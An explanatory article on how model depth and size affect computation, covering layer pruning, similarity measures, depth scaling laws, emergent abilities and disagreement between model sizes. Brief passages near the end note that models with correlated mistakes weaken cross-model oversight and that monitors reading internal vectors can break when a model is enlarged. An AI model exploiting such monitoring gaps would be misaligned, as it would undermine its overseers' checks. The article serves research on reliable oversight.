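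In April 2026, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues replied to both studies in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They argued that Hu and colleagues had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged their measurements over too many tokens. For their own task, they used short stories about families. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had between 2 and 10 family links, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to work out the relationship in one pass.

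Curth and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights, using 100 stories of each length. In most of the smaller models, accuracy measured with the logit lens started to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories. The earlier studies had failed to find this pattern, though Curth and colleagues call the evidence for it limited.

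The difference also doesn't seem to depend only on the number of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B has no more layers than the 1.5-billion-weight version, and eight fewer than the 3-billion-weight one. If the difference between these models is real, width or training must account for at least part of it.

In a second test, they changed one relationship in a story, which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original vector at one position and layer to see whether the original answer came back. If restoring the changed word's vector brings the original answer back at layer 5 but not at layer 15, the information has moved to other positions between those layers. In longer stories the information generally moved earlier, so the models combined relationships over more layers.

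Further training made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained smaller models, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, on 1,000 of these stories. When they trained all the weights, the correct answer appeared in later layers for longer stories, and the models used much more of their depth to combine information. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only the attention weights, and limited how those could change, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. The answers then appeared at about the same layer regardless of story length, although combining the information still took more layers for longer stories.

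A general language model may not have all its layers free for a long calculation, because it needs some of them for other work. So unused depth in an existing model is only weak evidence about what its added layers can do.

### Comparing a particular pair

A useful starting point for comparing two particular models is the set of questions that only the larger one answers correctly. If the larger model computes something new, it should matter on these questions. The controls described earlier also apply: the questions have single-token answers, and the models have the same training data and, if possible, differ only in depth or only in width.

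Besides measuring average similarity, a linear map can help locate the source of the larger model's advantage on questions that only it answers correctly. After fitting the map on ordinary text to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's, researchers can insert the predicted vectors into one layer of the larger model, at every position in the question, and run the remaining layers. If the larger model still answers correctly, the smaller model's vectors already contained the necessary information, and the advantage comes from how the larger model's later layers use it. If the larger model fails on these questions but still answers those that both models could answer, the map has probably lost something that the advantage depends on.

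The procedure needs a control, because even two models of the same size won't match perfectly if they start from different random weights. Mapping one onto the other shows how much error to expect when size doesn't differ.

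## Why many layers resemble one another, and what happens when some are removed

Layer pruning, which means deleting layers from a trained network, is an easy way to test the refinement view, since it needs only a trained model and a benchmark. If the network works almost as well without a layer, that layer was perhaps not computing anything new. Engineers also prune layers to make models faster and reduce their memory use.

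Language models can lose a quarter of their layers and still answer most of the multiple-choice questions they could answer before. But losing two or three layers can ruin their long mathematical arguments, so the measured damage depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Why a residual network survives losing a layer

In a network without shortcuts, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so deleting one breaks the only route from input to output. Residual connections create many routes. Suppose the input is 10 and each of two layers adds a tenth of what it receives. The first adds 1 and the second adds 1.1, which gives 12.1. We can split this result by route:

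10 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 12.1

The 10 skips both layers, each 1 passes through one layer, and the 0.1 passes through both. Deleting either layer leaves 11 instead of 12.1, about 9% too low. Without shortcuts, the same two layers would turn 10 into 0.1, and deleting one would give 1, ten times the original output.

Every added layer doubles the number of routes through the network. With 32 such layers there are about 4.3 billion routes, but 93% of the output arrives by those that pass through five layers or fewer. Dividing the output by route is exact only for linear layers, but it shows how a deep network can act like a collection of shallow ones. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) credits Veit, Wilber and Belongie with showing in 2016 that residual networks behave this way.

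Most of a model's output can come from paths through only a few layers, even when a particular answer depends on a path through many. If a model follows a chain of look-ups one layer at a time, it can reach the final answer only by the path through all of those layers. Deleting one of them would make that answer wrong while hardly changing the average output.

### Deleting up to half the layers

ShortGPT, a pruning method that Men and colleagues published in 2024, scores each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before the layer and the stream after it. The layers with the lowest scores are deleted. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShortGPT kept up to 85% of the original accuracy after removing 20–30% of the layers, and that later work raised this to over 90% with further training.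 Gromov and colleagues (2024) deleted a block of neighbouring layers and then retrained the model briefly. According to *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026), Gromov's group found that some models could do without up to half of their layers.

A layer can have a low Block Influence score even when everything it adds is in a new direction. If the stream is (3, 4) and a layer adds the perpendicular vector (−0.8, 0.6), the result is (2.2, 4.6). The cosine similarity between the old and new streams is 0.98, so the score is only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02.

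Layers with similar outputs aren't necessarily interchangeable either. Usama and Jung halved the depth of thirteen language models by grouping similar layers and keeping one from each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the layer with the highest Block Influence gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the one most similar to the rest of its group gave 450. The choice would have mattered little if the layers in each group all did the same job. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two perplexities were much closer, at 27 and 35.

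### Mathematics and code fail first

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four models, then trained each pruned model on answers the original had generated. The table gives each pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's, for the runs that used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove and the harder of two sets of training prompts.

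| Model | Multiple choice | School mathematics | Writing code | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | About 80% | 33% | 28% | 86% |

The multiple-choice results overstate how much ability survived, because a model that guessed every answer would still keep about half of Llama's score. Counting only the score above guessing, Llama kept about 84%, which is still better than its results in mathematics and code. Summarising mostly survived too, except in Mistral. Mistral may have done worse because it rambled, since removing a single layer made it continue after giving a valid answer.

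Mathematics seems to depend on more of the network, even in multiple-choice form. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and found that mathematics questions were sensitive to more of them than common-sense questions were. Both early and middle layers mattered for mathematics, though accuracy fell by at most about 6 percentage points.

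To give the pruned models the best chance of recovering their mathematical ability, Shrestha and colleagues also trained all the remaining weights on the original models' solutions to problems from the same collection as the test. Llama's score had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% and recovered to 51.5%. Qwen's had fallen from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

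Removing layers harms long chains of reasoning even more. Wang and colleagues removed layers from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult contest problems, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, the model also gained little from writing longer solutions. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore this ability, and the gap with the original model widened as the solutions grew longer.

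The effect of removing one layer is less clear. In one test, it made the AIME score collapse, while in another, Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer solutions after losing a layer. A smaller reasoning model got stuck in loops after losing a layer and repeated that 17 divides 83521 − 17 until it ran out of space.

### Lost steps or lost precision

Removing a layer can make long solutions fail even if the layer only made each prediction more precise. Suppose a solution takes 5,000 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it. If the model makes one such mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, it succeeds about 61% of the time. At one per 1,000, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The same increase in mistakes would hardly affect a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question. So the collapse on AIME does not by itself rule out the refinement view.

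Shrestha and colleagues ruled out this explanation for part of the damage by testing arithmetic with single-token answers. They asked the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. In Llama, removing a single layer near the middle could sharply reduce accuracy. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three models, where guessing a digit would give 10%. Further training brought Llama back to about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. In written solutions, a pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. Pruned models also wrote code that closed a square bracket with a round one.

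Arithmetic and matching brackets are specific computations, so their loss is better evidence for the new-computation view than the collapse of long solutions. But a model may fail after losing a layer either because that layer did the arithmetic or because later layers received vectors unlike those in training. Llama and Qwen partly recovered, which suggests that the changed vectors caused some of the damage. Layer count alone can't explain the rest, because the unpruned Qwen, with 28 layers, did better at mathematics than the unpruned Llama, with 32.

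More retraining might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. It still did poorly at simple arithmetic and solved only 23.9% of the school problems, about half the unpruned model's score. But Minitron's developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so even this result doesn't show that 16 layers are too few to learn those skills.

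### Three accounts of what many layers do

Removal experiments show which abilities suffer, but they don't explain why so many layers seem alike. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations.

In compositional assembly, the new-computation view of depth, layers build on one another, for example by going from words to phrases to meanings. A deeper model would have much the same early layers as a shallow one, followed by new layers for more abstract features. The vectors for simple inputs would stop changing early, because processing those inputs wouldn't require the later layers.

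In procedural assembly, each layer moves the vector one short, straight step, and together the steps approximate a smooth path, as a polygon with many sides approximates a circle. A deeper model takes shorter steps, and neighbouring steps point in similar directions.

In ensemble averaging, each layer separately approximates the same overall change, and the errors partly cancel. Suppose the stream should change by 1 and four layers estimate the change as 1.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. If each layer adds a quarter of its estimate, the total is 1.05, which is closer to 1 than any single estimate. A deeper model again takes smaller steps, but neighbouring steps may point in quite different directions because their errors are unrelated. Both ensemble averaging and procedural assembly fit the refinement view.

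To find out which account fits, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turned the stream in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 24-layer version with 410 million weights, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and each layer in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the change was spread evenly over these middle layers. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, but those Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents, rather than especially simple tokens.

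Across the Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers' contributions also pointed in very different directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in the Qwen 2.5 and OPT families and concluded that most layers average out one another's errors.

These measurements are good evidence that layers don't each work at a separate level of abstraction. A few groups of layers could still have different jobs, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, they traced how the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" leads to "Seattle". An early group of layers seemed to recall information about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract the city from it. Adding layers might enlarge both groups without creating a third. Averaging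 would then be compatible with the intermediate steps that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How loss depends on the number of layers

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much depth lowers the loss. They used 203 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models of many sizes, and fitted this formula:

loss = a/width^0.98 + b/depth^1.2 + c/data^0.30 + floor

Width is the length of the stream's vectors, and data is the number of training tokens. The floor is the loss that would remain however large these became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The margins of error on the exponents are 0.08 for width, 0.3 for depth and 0.01 for data. The formula was within 0.4% of the actual loss on average.

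Since 1.2 ± 0.3 is compatible with 1, Liu and colleagues describe the depth term as inversely proportional to depth. Suppose a 24-layer model has a width term of 0.10, a depth term of 0.08, a data term of 0.20 and a floor of 1.80. These numbers are invented, but they show what the exponent means when only depth changes:

| Layers | Depth term, exponent 1 | Loss | Depth term, exponent 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
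| 24 | 0.08 | 2.18 | 0.08 | 2.18 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.11 |
| 96 | 0.02 | 2.12 | 0.001 | 2.10 |

With an exponent of 1, doubling the depth halves the depth term and doesn't change the others. Each doubling therefore helps half as much as the one before, and adding layers can't make up for a narrow stream or too little data.

The first and last layers did not behave like the rest, so Liu and colleagues repeated the fit with the number of layers minus two. The depth exponent moved to 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to 1. But the fit is less certain than its small average error suggests. The Chinchilla models tend to get wider as they get deeper, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate. Liu and colleagues also left out the 40 points with the highest losses. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, the depth exponent came out at 1.01 ± 0.02, with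 a margin about one-fifteenth of the original. Because these estimates differ so much, it's safer to say that the exponent is probably near 1 than to rely on either margin.

The exponent matters because the accounts predict different values. If a smooth path is divided into n steps, following a straight line instead of the curve at each step causes an error proportional to 1/n². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √n times one error, so the total is proportional to 1/n^1.5. The loss depends on the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/n³. With averaging, each layer's error is proportional to 1/n, so the total error is proportional to 1/√n and the loss to 1/n.

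Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. The exponent was close to 1 when each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, so there was no smooth path. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, giving a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training.

However, the exponent also stayed near 1 for smooth teachers when training was incomplete, especially if the teacher gave nearly all the probability to one answer. Language models often make such near-certain predictions and may not be fully trained in this sense. An exponent of 1 therefore doesn't exclude a smooth path. The case for averaging also depends on neighbouring layers' contributions pointing in different directions, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

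A formula for average loss can also miss a rare computation. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires a step that only a deeper model can perform, and that step cuts the loss on that token from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.004. At a loss of 2.2, the formula's typical error of 0.4% is about 0.009, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from error.

### Normalisation and weak late layers

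One proposed reason for weak late layers is where a transformer normalises its vectors. Most current language models use pre-normalisation, which means they normalise the copy of the stream that enters each part of a layer, then add that part's output to the unnormalised stream. The stream keeps growing, while each layer's input stays about the same size.

For example, suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. Before layer 5, the stream has length 2, and the layer turns it by about 27 degrees. Before layer 64, the stream has length 7.9, so a vector of the same length turns it by only about 7 degrees.

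Sun and colleagues called this problem the curse of depth in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the argument, the variance of the stream can grow exponentially with depth, much faster than in the example, until late layers barely change their input. The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, which prevents this growth but makes deep models harder to train. Newer remedies include smaller starting weights, rescaling signals inside the network and other kinds of normalisation.

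Such changes can increase the late layers' share of the stream, but that doesn't necessarily mean those layers compute anything new. To find out, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their normalisation and repeat the removal tests on each.

Some evidence suggests that normalisation does not fully explain the similarity between layers. Gahtan and colleagues trained Gemma-style models with and without an extra normalisation of each layer's output, and the layers were almost equally similar in both, although the runs were short and the models had only 270 million weights. In Pythia, the middle layers all turned the stream by similar angles instead of turning it less towards the end. The training method also matters, since the late layers kept improving answers in Kapl and colleagues' grown models but not in a conventionally trained model with the same architecture.

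### Running sums look alike anyway

Gahtan and colleagues point out a more basic problem with inferring redundancy from similarity. Each state of the residual stream contains everything earlier layers added, except what a later layer erased, so neighbouring states look alike even if every layer adds something unrelated to the rest.

They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when texts with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. Suppose every layer's contribution is equally large and unrelated to the others. The state after layer 1 then has one part, and the state after layer 3 has three, one of which they share. Their CKA is 1/3. In general, the CKA between an earlier layer i and a later layer j is i/j. For three layers, this gives:

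| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Gahtan and colleagues summarize such a table with a number they call effective depth. Hu and colleagues use the same name for layer numbers, which are a different quantity. The Gahtan formula amounts to dividing 1 by the average of all the entries. If all the states were identical, the average and the effective depth would both be 1, and if the states were unrelated, the effective depth would equal the number of layers. The nine entries above add up to 6, so their average is 2/3 and the effective depth is 1.5.

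For L layers, the entries above the diagonal in column j are 1/j, 2/j and so on up to (j − 1)/j, which add up to (j − 1)/2. Adding all the columns, doubling the result for the other half of the table and including the L ones on the diagonal gives L(L + 1)/2. The table has L² entries, so

effective depth = L² ÷ (L(L + 1)/2) = 2L/(L + 1)

The effective depth is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2, however many layers there are. No two layers in this example add the same thing, so the low effective depth does not show that 30 layers are wasted.

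Gahtan and colleagues compared sixteen language models with this reference value. Fifteen were below it, including all but the last of these:

| Model | Layers | Reference | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 |

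Mistral is 21% below the reference, and Qwen 3.5 4B is 44% below. Gemma's high value seems to come from a few unusually large vectors, since it also fell well below the reference when the researchers corrected for them.

The shortfall arises largely because different layers tend to add vectors that vary in similar ways from text to text. This is evidence of overlap, but Gahtan and colleagues refuse to call it unused depth. One reason is that networks with random weights gave values in the same low range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value was about 1.1 with random weights and 1.47 with trained weights. An untrained network does no useful work, so we can't use the measure to determine how much useful work a trained one does.

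CKA is also unaffected by rotations. If a layer swapped the first two entries of every vector, the CKA between its input and output would be exactly 1, even though a later layer that used only the first entry would receive different information.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, Usama and Jung found 125 pairs of non-adjacent layers with a CKA of at least 0.8, compared with 26 adjacent pairs, and took this as evidence of widespread redundancy. The model's 28 layers form 351 non-adjacent pairs and 27 adjacent ones, so the shares are 36% and 96%. By the i/j rule, 46 non-adjacent pairs would be above 0.8 even if the layers' contributions were unrelated. Qwen's 125 is well above that, so accumulation explains only part of the similarity.

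Layers can add useful information even when their states look much the same. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, fed information from later layers of frozen language models back into earlier ones. In a small Gemma 3 model with a perplexity of 30.8, repeating layer 4's own state at that layer raised perplexity to 31.1, while inserting the state from layer 11 there lowered it to 29.7. Inserting only the difference between the two states worked best, lowering perplexity to 29.2. The layers in between had therefore added information that the model could use, though this doesn't show how much each contributed.

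### Reading a redundancy result

Researchers who call layers redundant should name the benchmarks on which the model still performs well without them. They should correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, and test both arithmetic with one-token answers and problems that need long solutions. If the model fails only on the long solutions, small errors may be accumulating, but if it also fails on one-token arithmetic, it has lost something more specific.

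Removing layers one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. If two layers each store the same fact, the network loses it only when both are removed. Researchers should therefore remove layers together as well as separately.

Researchers can test whether an ability needs the extra layers by comparing the pruned model with one of the same reduced depth trained from scratch. If the model trained from scratch has the ability and the pruned one doesn't, the cause is damage to the trained weights, not too little depth. If the pruned model regains the ability after retraining, the remaining layers are enough to support it, even if it previously depended on the deleted ones. The full model should get the same further training, or an improvement from the new data could be mistaken for recovery.

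Researchers need to compare similarity scores with 2L/(L + 1), or the equivalent for another measure, and with the same network's score before training. Even a score well below both shows only that the layers' contributions overlap. To find out whether the model needs those layers, researchers still have to remove them.

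## Predicting a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one

Developers planning a larger model have to predict its behaviour from tests on smaller ones. If size adds only precision, this should be fairly easy, because a few small models would show how quickly errors shrink as models grow. But if size adds new computations, those tests should fail to predict some of the larger model's behaviour.

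A larger model's average loss is the easiest to predict from a smaller one, its scores on particular tasks are harder, and its answers to single questions are the hardest.

### Average loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that researchers have already trained, that gives the loss for any model size and amount of training data. The Chinchilla study of 2022, whose data Liu and colleagues later used to separate width from depth, arrived at

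loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.16, and the formula gives:

| Weights | Size term | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.18 | 2.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 0.04 | 1.89 |

To forecast a large model's loss, developers train several small ones in the same way, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the large model's scale. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023 and accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

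Forecasts for much larger models are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a very large model with plenty of data, nearly all the remaining loss is the floor, so the choice of fit changes the forecast by an amount larger than the size term in every row except the first.

A loss curve can be smooth and predictable even if the refinement view is false, so it is weaker evidence for that view than it seems. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Lacking the most common skill adds 1 to the loss, lacking the second most common adds 1/4, lacking the third adds 1/9, and so on. Models learn the most common skills first, and larger models have room for more skills.

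| Skills learned | Loss from missing skills |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 |
| 20 | 0.0488 |
| 40 | 0.0247 |
| 80 | 0.0124 |

Each doubling roughly halves the loss. The first three rows are enough to predict the fourth model's loss to within 1%, yet that model has 40 skills that the third lacks. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that real scaling laws arise in roughly this way. That is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic alone shows that an accurate loss forecast can't settle the dispute.

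### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that small models lack them, large models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In a well-known example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the version with 175 billion solved 80%.

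Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as right only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
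| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

As models grow, their accuracy per token improves steadily, while their score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this effect. On a test of 50 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a 56% chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability at all.

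When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option highest.

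The reply shows that someone who measured the right quantity could have predicted many of these jumps. The jumps still matter to users, because a user receives the whole answer, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Judged on whole answers, the model in the first row succeeds about once in 87 attempts and the one in the last row about four times in five.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the answer. A model could reach the same 0.80 by always getting 16 easy tokens right and 4 hard ones wrong. It would then never produce a correct answer, and a larger model that could also compute the hard tokens would raise whole-answer accuracy from 0 to 1. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring accuracy at each position. A small rise at every position fits the refinement view, while a jump from chance to nearly perfect at a few positions suggests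 that the larger model is computing something the smaller one was not.

Finer scoring doesn't always remove the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several studies, including one by Du and colleagues, that well-chosen scores reduce it but do not eliminate it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines another problem with multiple-choice tests. To forecast a model's score, one has to predict both how much probability it will give the right option and how it will divide the rest among the wrong ones. For example, two models might each give the right option a probability of 40%. If one gives the wrong options 45%, 10% and 5%, it answers incorrectly. If the other gives them 20% each, it answers correctly.

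### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and published 11 of them in 2023. In one, models had to complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead.

The larger model is better at its training task here, since "fonder" nearly always follows those words in real text, but it is worse at what the user asked for. The same improvement can therefore lower the loss and make the answer worse.

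Inverse scaling doesn't necessarily continue. The contest used models with up to 280 billion weights. When Jason Wei and colleagues tested the same 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion weights, only 4 still showed inverse scaling. On 6 others, scores fell and then rose again, and on the remaining one they only rose. A trend over three or four sizes can therefore reverse, and anyone who had fitted a line to the falling part of a U-shaped curve would have predicted the wrong direction for the largest model. All of these models are several years old, so the results are a poor guide to which tasks current models fail.

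### How often task scores follow a curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data to find out how often task scores follow a linear scaling law. Under such a law, the suitably transformed score falls on a straight line when plotted against the loss.

The 20-token example is an ideal case. If the loss on each token is −ln(p), the natural logarithm of the score for whole answers is exactly −20 times the loss. At p = 0.90, the loss is 0.105 and the score is about 0.12, whose logarithm is about −2.1. Someone who knew this relationship could predict the sudden jump in the score from the loss alone.

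Lourie and colleagues found that real scores closely fitted a linear law in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A task that doesn't fit a straight line may still follow some other regular curve, so the 39% may understate the share of tasks that scale reliably. But to predict a large model's score, developers would have to know which curve the task follows before they trained the model.

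Part of the irregularity is noise. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which can easily hide a real gain of 3 points. The average over 25 such tests has a standard error of only 1 point. This helps explain why, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, researchers can predict aggregate benchmark scores better than scores on individual tasks. Poor tuning adds to the problem because, as *Small-Scale Experiments* points out, a task forecast includes every tuning error in the loss forecast plus those from the later training stages.

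Many researchers now predict task scores from the loss instead of from size or compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the size, the architecture or the way of splitting text into tokens changes. If that holds generally, size gives a model no abilities beyond those that come with its loss. A larger model can reach a loss that a smaller one can't, or reach the same loss with less training.

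Kapl and colleagues' grown models fit this rule poorly, because they solved more mathematical word problems than conventionally trained models with almost the same loss. The rule may therefore be a good approximation that fails for some ways of training. It would be unwise to rely on the loss alone, particularly for enlarged models.

### Single answers

Two models can have similar scores and still disagree on many questions. To measure this, researchers give both models the same questions in the same format, remove any randomness in how the models choose tokens, and count the results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

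| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 670 | 30 |
| Smaller model wrong | 80 | 220 |

The score rises from 70% to 75%, but 80 answers have changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The models may also give different wrong answers to some of the 220 questions that both got wrong.

The 30 new mistakes may have nothing to do with size, because two networks of the same size also disagree when they are trained from different random weights. If one run of the smaller model typically gets 30 questions wrong that another run gets right, retraining the smaller model would introduce as many new mistakes as switching to the larger one. The baseline should therefore be the disagreement between two training runs of the same size. With a baseline of zero, almost any change would look like an effect of size.

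Zhong and colleagues built such a baseline for BERT, an early language model, in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). They trained ten versions of each size from different random starting points and adapted each version to a task five times, which gave 50 models per size. If 45 of the small models and only 20 of the large ones answer a question correctly, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the 50 models come from only ten pretraining runs, so they provide less evidence than 50 independently pretrained models would.

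After allowing for this noise, Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-Large was worse than the much smaller BERT-Mini on at least 1–4% of questions, depending on the task, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 percentage points higher. So "the same answers with smaller errors" does not quite describe even these closely related models. Still, questions on which accuracy improved from the small model to the medium one also tended to improve from the medium one to the large one, so the changes were not random.

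BERT is tiny by current standards, and training 50 versions of a leading model would be far too expensive. A developer who has enlarged an existing model and trained it further can get a cheaper baseline by giving the original model the same further training and counting how many of its answers change. If more answers change in the enlarged model, the additional changes are more plausibly due to its size.

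Whether a network is made wider or deeper also affects which mistakes it makes. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that wide and deep image classifiers made different patterns of errors across categories even when their overall accuracy was similar. On ImageNet, wide networks did slightly better on scenes and deep ones on consumer goods.

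Networks that perform equally well on one task can also differ on another. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) trained wide and narrow networks to the same test accuracy, then fitted a simple classifier for a new task on top of each. The classifier on the wide network performed substantially better. This difference didn't show up in the original test because the extra information in the wide network's hidden nodes hadn't affected its answers on that task.

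Among recent language models, those with higher scores seem to make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by score and measured how similar each model's answers were to those of other developers' models in the same group.

Raw agreement would have been misleading, because accurate models agree more often by chance. If two models make independent mistakes and are each right 60% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 52% of questions (0.36 + 0.16). At 90% accuracy, the figure is 82%. A standard correction is

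similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models with 90% accuracy agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a measure based on the same principle that also accounts for the probabilities the models give each option and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

The trend may arise because better models are approaching the same way of solving problems, which would fit the refinement view. It may also arise because developers train on much of the same text. The groups are based on scores rather than numbers of weights, so the finding concerns ability, not size. In practice, a second strong model from another developer may be a poor check on the first, since the two are likely to miss the same questions.

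### When more than the size changes

A comparison like Zhong and colleagues' requires models that differ only in size. The best-known recent models differ in other ways too, and outsiders often can't tell how large they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists model architecture and size among the confidential details that external reviewers may not disclose. Leading laboratories publish few layer counts, so most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from open models such as Llama and Qwen.

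Training methods have also changed a great deal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning have made new abilities possible with less training than before. Models can now write out long solutions, which gives them more computational steps without added layers.

In a more recent example, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of Anthropic's research in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

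Size could still have mattered. METR's finding concerns only the increase in speed, so compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 models to extra nodes and layers.

### Testing an enlarged model

Someone who receives an enlarged model should first ask what else changed. The training data, the instructions added to every prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of digits stored for each weight can all affect its behaviour. If the developer doesn't provide this information, it is safest to treat the model as a new one.

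The next step is the output check described earlier for function-preserving expansions. If the old and new networks give the same raw scores apart from rounding, every result about the smaller model's answers still applies. Even then, the larger model needs more memory and time, and a monitor that reads the model's internal vectors may stop working, because what was layer 20 may now be layer 30. With further training, the larger network can also learn functions that the smaller one couldn't compute, so results from fine-tuning the smaller one are not a reliable guide to fine-tuning the larger one.

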